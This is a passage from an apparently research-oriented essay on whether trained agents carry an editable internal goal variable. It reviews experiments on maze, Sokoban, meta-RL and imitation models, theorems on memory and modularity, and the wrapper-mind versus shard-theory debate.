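| Sokoban: planned movements | Usually solved the level by a longer route | No | None |

None of these edits made an agent competently pursue a new final goal without training on it. The weight transplant comes closest, but each transplant needs a donor that has already trained for the new reward. It shows that the difference between two trained agents can be small, but it doesn't provide a way to write a new goal into an agent directly.

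The edits that worked without training all changed locations or directions on a grid. Their success may depend as much on the networks' architecture as on how the agents represent goals. The maze and Sokoban agents are both convolutional, so their channels are laid out like the board, and a researcher who wants to mark a square knows roughly which number to change. The structure of the Craftax transformer gives no similar clue about where to find a goal such as "kill cows".

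An experiment could go further by putting both cheese and a gem in the maze and editing the cheese-trained agent to seek the gem. The edit should keep working without adjustment when the gem moves. Editing an activation that marks a square would fail this test, because it would keep sending the mouse to the gem's old position. To pass, the network would have to represent what the agent seeks separately from where that thing is, and an agent rewarded only for cheese may never have needed that separation.

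## Does a goal variable form when goals vary but are never stated?

An agent rewarded only for cheese doesn't need to record what it is seeking, because its goal never changes. If the goal changes and the agent isn't told, it may have to work out the current goal and remember it. It might then develop a *goal variable*, which is something in its activations that holds the current goal and that someone can alter to redirect the agent.

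Training can leave the goal unstated in three ways. In the first, the reward never changes, as with the maze and Craftax agents, so the goal can be built into the weights.

In the second, the goal varies between episodes and the agent has to infer it from rewards or observations. Suppose the goal in the nine-square grid is on square 4 or 6, and the agent isn't told which. An agent that starts on square 1 should try square 4 first, since it is one move down. If it gets no reward there, it should go back through square 1 towards square 6. The agent sees the same thing on both visits to square 1 but needs to move in different directions, so it has to remember that it has ruled out square 4.

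In the third, a network learns to imitate other agents with different, unlabelled goals. Suppose the demonstrators head for square 4 or square 6 equally often and choose a move towards their goal 90% of the time. If one of them steps right from square 2, it is 90% likely to be heading for 6. The network should therefore predict that the demonstrator's next move, from square 3, will be down with a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, instead of 0.5. To predict well, the network needs an estimate of another agent's goal.

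### What sharing would save

An agent trained on many goals might learn knowledge that they share, partly because this takes less space than storing a separate policy for each goal. Suppose an environment has 1,000 states and four actions, and each action always has the same result in a given state. A table of the best action in every state has 1,000 entries, and each goal needs its own table. A table of the dynamics has 4,000 entries and can be used for every goal, with perhaps one more entry to specify each goal.

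| Number of goals | Entries for separate policies | Entries for shared dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 4,001 |
| 4 | 4,000 | 4,004 |
| 5 | 5,000 | 5 + 4,000 = 4,005 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 4,100 |

Sharing saves space only when there are more goals than actions, which here means more than four goals. This is only an illustration, and real networks may behave differently. The last column leaves out the planner that turns the dynamics into actions. If the planner took the space of 6,000 entries, sharing would save space only with more than ten goals. The entries also differ in size. Naming one of four actions takes 2 bits, while naming one of 1,000 states takes about 10, so the threshold measured in bits rises from 4 goals to 20, again without the planner.

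Neural networks don't store either table in full, and ordinary training doesn't directly minimise storage. A planner also takes time at every step, while a table of ready answers doesn't. The argument is therefore fairly strong for agents with thousands of goals and weak for agents with a handful. Even with thousands of goals, it only supports sharing across goals, not the existence of a separate goal.

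### Networks evolved under changing goals

Biologists have a related hypothesis about why organisms have distinct parts. In 2005, Kashtan and Alon proposed that *modularly varying goals*, which change over time but keep the same sub-problems, favour networks made of modules. They evolved tiny neural networks to recognise certain patterns in the left and right halves of an image four pixels wide and two high. When the goal was always "left and right", the networks evolved without distinct modules. When the goal alternated every few generations between "left and right" and "left or right", the networks reportedly evolved one module for each half and a small final part that combined their outputs. Only that final part had to change when the goal did.

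This is very close to internal separation, because two modules handle shared perception and a third handles the goal. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) supports the idea with a model simple enough to solve mathematically. The model also provides a possible reason why changing goals can speed up evolution.

The neural-network experiment has proved hard to repeat. *Introduction - what is modularity, and why should we care?* describes an attempt by a group that formed at the 2022 AI Safety Camp. The group tried different mutation rates, population sizes and selection strategies, but its networks stayed non-modular under both fixed and alternating goals. It had simplified some details of the original method, though a general effect should survive small changes in method. The group did not attempt a second experiment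 by Kashtan and Alon, which used logic circuits.

The group suggested that alternating between the same two goals may favor a non-modular network in which a few lucky changes turn "and" into "or". Such a network might adapt to that one switch even faster than a modular network. Modules would help more with changes the network had never faced. The group therefore proposed drawing each new goal at random from a large set with the same sub-problems and never repeating one. A good swap test similarly uses held-out goals.

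Modules may instead arise from pressure to have few connections. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, evolved networks under pressure both to perform well and to have few connections. These networks became significantly more modular than networks selected for performance alone, and they adapted more easily to new conditions. If this explanation is right, changing goals may favor modules without creating them. Ordinary training of artificial networks doesn't penalize connections unless a designer adds a penalty.

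Evolution also adapted all these networks to new goals by changing their connections. None had to detect a change of goal during its lifetime, so the experiments provide evidence about how a network might store a goal in its weights, but only indirect evidence about whether it would form a goal variable in its activations.

### Agents that infer their task

In *meta-reinforcement learning*, an agent trains on many tasks so that it can learn a new one quickly. Duan and colleagues introduced a simple version called RL² in 2016. At each step, a network with a memory receives the observation, its previous action and the reward that followed. The memory carries over between attempts at the same task and resets only when the task changes. Training maximizes the total reward over all attempts at a task, so the network can do better by exploring in early attempts and using what it finds in later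 ones. The weights stay fixed after training, so the agent must store anything it learns about a new task in its memory.

RL² has no designated place for the goal. Its memory must contain enough information to distinguish tasks that require different actions, but we can't tell from good performance whether the goal is stored in a separate part of that memory or mixed with everything else the agent has seen.

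VariBAD, which Zintgraf and colleagues introduced in 2019, does provide a place:

1. An encoder reads the episode so far and outputs a short description of the task, along with how uncertain it is about each number in the description.
2. A decoder learns to predict rewards and state changes from the description, including those later in the episode.
3. The policy receives the current state and the encoder's output.

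In a five-by-five grid with a hidden goal, the agent searched the squares systematically, and the decoder's predictions narrowed to fewer possible locations as the agent ruled squares out. Nobody labelled the goals, so the agent learned what its description of the task should contain. But the designers decided that there would be a description and that the policy would receive it, as they did for the subgoals in hierarchical agents. When tasks differ in their dynamics as well as their rewards, the description covers both, so it is more a task variable than a goal variable.

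The ARC Prize Foundation's benchmark ARC-AGI-3 tests goal inference in much more capable systems. Its small interactive games come without instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and what counts as winning. People can solve all of the games, but the frontier systems available when the foundation released the benchmark in March 2026 scored below 1%.

Because the games are designed to be unfamiliar, a high score is good evidence that a system can infer unstated goals, but it is not evidence of how the system does so internally. A language model can write down its guess about the goal while it reasons and reread it before each move. The goal would then be stored in the text, so the network would not need a lasting goal variable of its own.

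### Steering a network that imitated unlabelled goals

The most direct evidence comes from the third situation. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) recorded expert agents that visited coloured places in a particular order while avoiding walls and other colours. Some agents moved around a grid, and others controlled the joints of a simulated four-legged robot. The recordings contained observations and actions but no rewards or subgoals. The researchers trained one sequence model per environment to predict the next action from everything before it, as well as the next observation.

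In the grid, linear probes could decode the expert's current subgoal from the model's activations. The probes assigned a higher probability to the correct subgoal as the expert moved, which suggests that the model was inferring the subgoal from the expert's behaviour.

Kobayashi and colleagues then tried to control the model. They froze its weights and trained one small matrix, *U*, for each subgoal. The matrix changes the activations, *e*, between two layers:

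*e* ← *e* + *Ue*

The model should head for the blue place when the matrix for blue is switched on. The researchers tested this on tasks with more subgoals than any in training, in orders that didn't occur in training. The model solved these tasks at a high rate in both environments when they switched the matrices on in the right order. The edits worked best near the middle of the network, although probes could still read the subgoal in the last layers. A probe can therefore find a goal in layers that aren't the best place to change it.

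This comes closer to a successful internal swap test than the edits to the maze and Craftax agents. The matrix supplied only the destination, so the frozen weights had to supply the skill of walking there and getting round the walls. But the researchers trained each matrix on recordings labelled with the true subgoals, so the matrices may have added a new goal input to the network instead of using an existing one.

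Their next experiment used no labels. A second network, the *metacontroller*, learned to produce the matrices itself, using only the task of predicting the experts' actions. During this training it could see the whole recorded episode, including what happened later. At each step, a gate between 0 and 1 determines whether to keep the current setting:

new setting = gate × fresh proposal + (1 − gate) × old setting

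The metacontroller received no information about when the subgoals changed, but the gate learned to stay near 0 and jump to about 1 when the expert moved on to its next subgoal. The settings also acquired recognisable meanings, such as "go to blue", that held in new layouts.

When Kobayashi and colleagues instead trained the model and the metacontroller together, this structure mostly disappeared. The gate usually opened only once, at the start, and a single setting stayed in place for the whole episode. They conclude that first training the model to predict actions gives it an internal representation that matches the subgoals, and that the model has to stay frozen for the metacontroller to find it.

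The structure was useful for learning new tasks. The researchers rewarded the agent only for completing a long, unfamiliar sequence of subgoals. Varying individual actions at random succeeded about once in a million attempts, so standard fine-tuning had almost nothing to learn from. Reinforcement learning that chose the metacontroller's settings instead of individual actions reached a high success rate. None of the alternatives they tried succeeded within a million episodes.

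The results are neat partly because of the set-up. Every task was a list of coloured places, so the recordings divided cleanly into subgoals. Training also penalised the metacontroller for passing on too much information, which encouraged it to change settings rarely. Kobayashi and colleagues advise caution about how far the results extend beyond such controlled tasks. The experiments also only recombined familiar subgoals and did not introduce new ones.

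The variable also began as an estimate of another agent's goal. Changing it redirects the model because the model acts by predicting what an expert would do next. An agent with its own reward could hold the same estimate but act on it differently, for instance by getting to blue first when it infers that a rival is heading there.

### What success requires memory to keep

Nayebi proved that an agent, whatever its design, needs memory to keep its average shortfall on bets low when the right bet depends on something it can no longer see. Two corollaries extend this result to structured sets of tasks, and a third shows its limits.

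The first concerns bets that fall into separate blocks. Suppose half the bets are about where the walls are and half are about where the reward is. A *merger* occurs when two histories leave the agent with the same memory although a bet in the block has opposite answers for them, each correct with a probability of at least ½ + *γ*. For every block,

chance of a merger ≤ 2 × average shortfall / (*p* × *c*), where *c* = 4*γ*/(1 + 2*γ*)

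Here *p* is the share of all bets that belong to the block, and the chance is for a random pair of histories and a random bet from the block. With an average shortfall of 1% and *γ* = 0.4, the limit is 4.5% for each half, so an agent that remembers the walls but forgets the reward can't keep its average shortfall that low. But for a block that makes up only 5% of the bets, the limit rises to 45%, so an agent can do badly on rare questions and still do well on average.

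The second corollary concerns a hidden *regime* that affects the right answer, such as whether the reward is currently on square 4 or square 6. The same question can then require opposite bets even when the agent's latest observation is identical. With the same numbers as before, the agent's memory can merge such cases at most 2.25% of the time. Nayebi compares this memory to a mood or bodily need that influences behaviour across many tasks. The result is the best theoretical reason to expect an agent whose goal varies without announcement to carry that goal in its memory.

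Neither corollary requires the agent to store the goal in a separate part. Suppose it has to remember whether there is a wall and which square pays, and does so with a single number:

| | Goal on 4 | Goal on 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Wall | 1 | 4 |
| No wall | 3 | 2 |

This code keeps every distinction, so it satisfies both corollaries. But changing the goal from 4 to 6 means adding 3 if there is a wall and subtracting 1 if there isn't, so no single edit changes the goal and leaves the knowledge of the wall alone. The first result, which Nayebi calls informational modularity, concerns which facts the memory preserves, not how they are arranged.

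The third corollary makes this limit explicit. If two agents have a vanishing shortfall on the same bets and keep no unnecessary distinctions, their memories must be the same except for relabelling. The scrambled code is a relabelling of a tidy one that has one digit for the wall and another for the goal, so the two are equivalent under the theorem. But the tidy code would be much easier to edit for someone trying to retarget the agent.

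### Reasons to expect a mixture

Experiments suggest that ordinary networks often learn the same function more than once. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás and colleagues (2021) searched trained networks for the weights needed for each of several functions. They report that the networks often used different weights for different functions but tended not to reuse weights when the same function was needed in another place. For example, a network that had to add two different pairs of numbers learned addition twice, which is a simple form of the nine-routines problem.

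In *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, Mittal and colleagues (2022) tested whether building a network out of modules helps. They generated data from several distinct rules, so they knew how the modules should ideally divide the work. Networks whose modules matched the rules did well, particularly when there were many rules, but ordinary training often failed to produce that match. Some modules handled most of the data, or several modules shared a rule. Both studies concern functions in supervised learning rather than agents' goals, but they still count against assuming that a useful division will appear just because it would be efficient.

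A more basic objection is that an agent's model of the world may depend on its goal from the start. In *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) argue that the descriptive and evaluative sides of a world model can develop together. They define a goal as a preference between probability distributions over experiences, where an experience is a sequence of actions and observations. Distributions that the agent likes equally form a single *telic state*, from the Greek for "end" or "purpose".

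If you only want to reach the park, every route that gets you there falls into the same telic state. If you also want coffee, the routes that pass the café fall into a different telic state from the rest. An agent whose only goal had been to reach the park might never have learned which routes pass the café. If it were then given the goal of getting coffee, it would lack the necessary knowledge, just as a reward for lighting the lamp fails when the world model omits the lamp.

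An earlier paper, *States as goal-directed concepts* (Amir, Niv and Langdon, 2024), applied the idea to rats that chose between two wells of sugar water. The researchers fitted a goal to each rat's choices, expressed as weights on larger amounts, shorter delays and one side over the other. For one rat shown in detail, reaction times were correlated with the telic states calculated from its weights, but had no consistent relation to trial number. This suggests that telic states can usefully describe behaviour. The study doesn't test whether a rat's knowledge of the wells is separate from what it wants from them.

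Amir and colleagues also rely on the kind of separation they question. To work out which experiences a policy will produce, they assume that the agent has a fixed model of its environment, and they leave aside how it acquires one. That model stays the same whichever goal determines how the experiences are grouped into states. Their argument also weakens as the number of goals grows. An agent that sometimes wants to go to the park and sometimes wants coffee has to keep the distinctions that matter for either, and with enough different goals these distinctions amount to something like a general map.

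Behaviour alone can't answer this question, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They divide an agent into a reward function and a *planner*, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. Suppose an agent in the grid always takes the shortest route to square 6. It could be a good planner with a reward for reaching square 6, a perverse planner that always takes the worst action by its reward function and is penalised for reaching square 6, or a planner that follows the same routes whatever the reward. All three behave identically in every situation. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, because the two odd combinations of planner and reward are about as simple as the sensible one.

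Experiments on the network's internals can rule out some of these explanations. If changing one variable sends the agent to square 4 by the shortest route, the third explanation is wrong, because that planner would have ignored the change. The perverse planner remains possible, because the edit could be described as moving the penalty. That ambiguity makes no practical difference to someone who only wants to redirect the agent.

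### One goal or many drives

Alignment researchers disagree about what these pressures would produce in a much more capable agent. In *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* (2022), Thane Ruthenis argues that training a capable agent in varied environments pushes it towards becoming a *wrapper-mind*, a mind in which one fixed goal governs everything else, including its knowledge and skills.

Ruthenis starts from the fact that rules of thumb stop working in unfamiliar places. An agent that has to succeed anywhere must be able to produce new rules as it goes, and something has to determine what those rules are for. If an agent can win games unlike any it has seen, it must be able to work out what winning means in each one. A compressed list of goals would be enough for familiar games, but for new ones Ruthenis expects the agent to derive the local goal from a representation that doesn't depend on the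 particular game and stays close to what training rewarded.

Alex Turner and Quintin Pope developed the main alternative, *shard theory*, in 2022. They expect training to produce many drives, or shards, that different situations activate. Their best argument is that a reward strengthens the computations that led to it, which were responding to a particular situation. A child who gets juice after reaching for a glass becomes more likely to reach for juice when it is nearby. The child doesn't need to represent reward, or whatever purpose it was meant to serve, for this to happen.

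Early drives also influence later training, because an agent partly chooses its own experience. An agent that first found a reward on square 6 may keep going there and rarely discover that square 4 now gives a larger one. On this view, an agent facing a new game could notice familiar signs, such as a locked exit or a rising score, and do what worked when it saw them before, without consulting a general goal of winning. Animals are the usual comparison. Hunger, fear and affection helped our ancestors to reproduce, but most people don't aim to have as many descendants as possible, even now that they understand evolution.

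The two views predict different results from experiments.

| Experiment | One explicit goal | Many drives |
|---|---|---|
| Find a goal representation in some environments and edit it in others | The edit redirects the agent everywhere | It works only in similar situations |
| Offer an unfamiliar way to achieve what training rewarded | The agent uses it once it understands it | The agent mostly carries on as before |
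| Set two familiar cues against each other | The choice depends on which serves the goal | It depends on which cue is stronger or closer |

The maze agent fits the last column to some extent, since it was more likely to pursue cheese that was nearby. But it trained on one reward in one kind of maze, and Ruthenis's argument concerns agents that must cope with unfamiliar environments. A system with a high score on ARC-AGI-3 would be a better example of such an agent, but the score would fit both views. The system could have reached it by deriving each game's objective from a general idea of winning, or by recognising enough cues.

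Kobayashi and colleagues' model has passed a small version of the first test, because "go to blue" kept working in new layouts. But blue looks the same in every layout, so this setting could be part of a single drive that one cue activates. To favour the wrapper-mind view, an edit would have to work for a goal that looks different in each environment, such as winning. Changing "win" to "lose" in a few games would have to make the agent lose competently in games it had never played.
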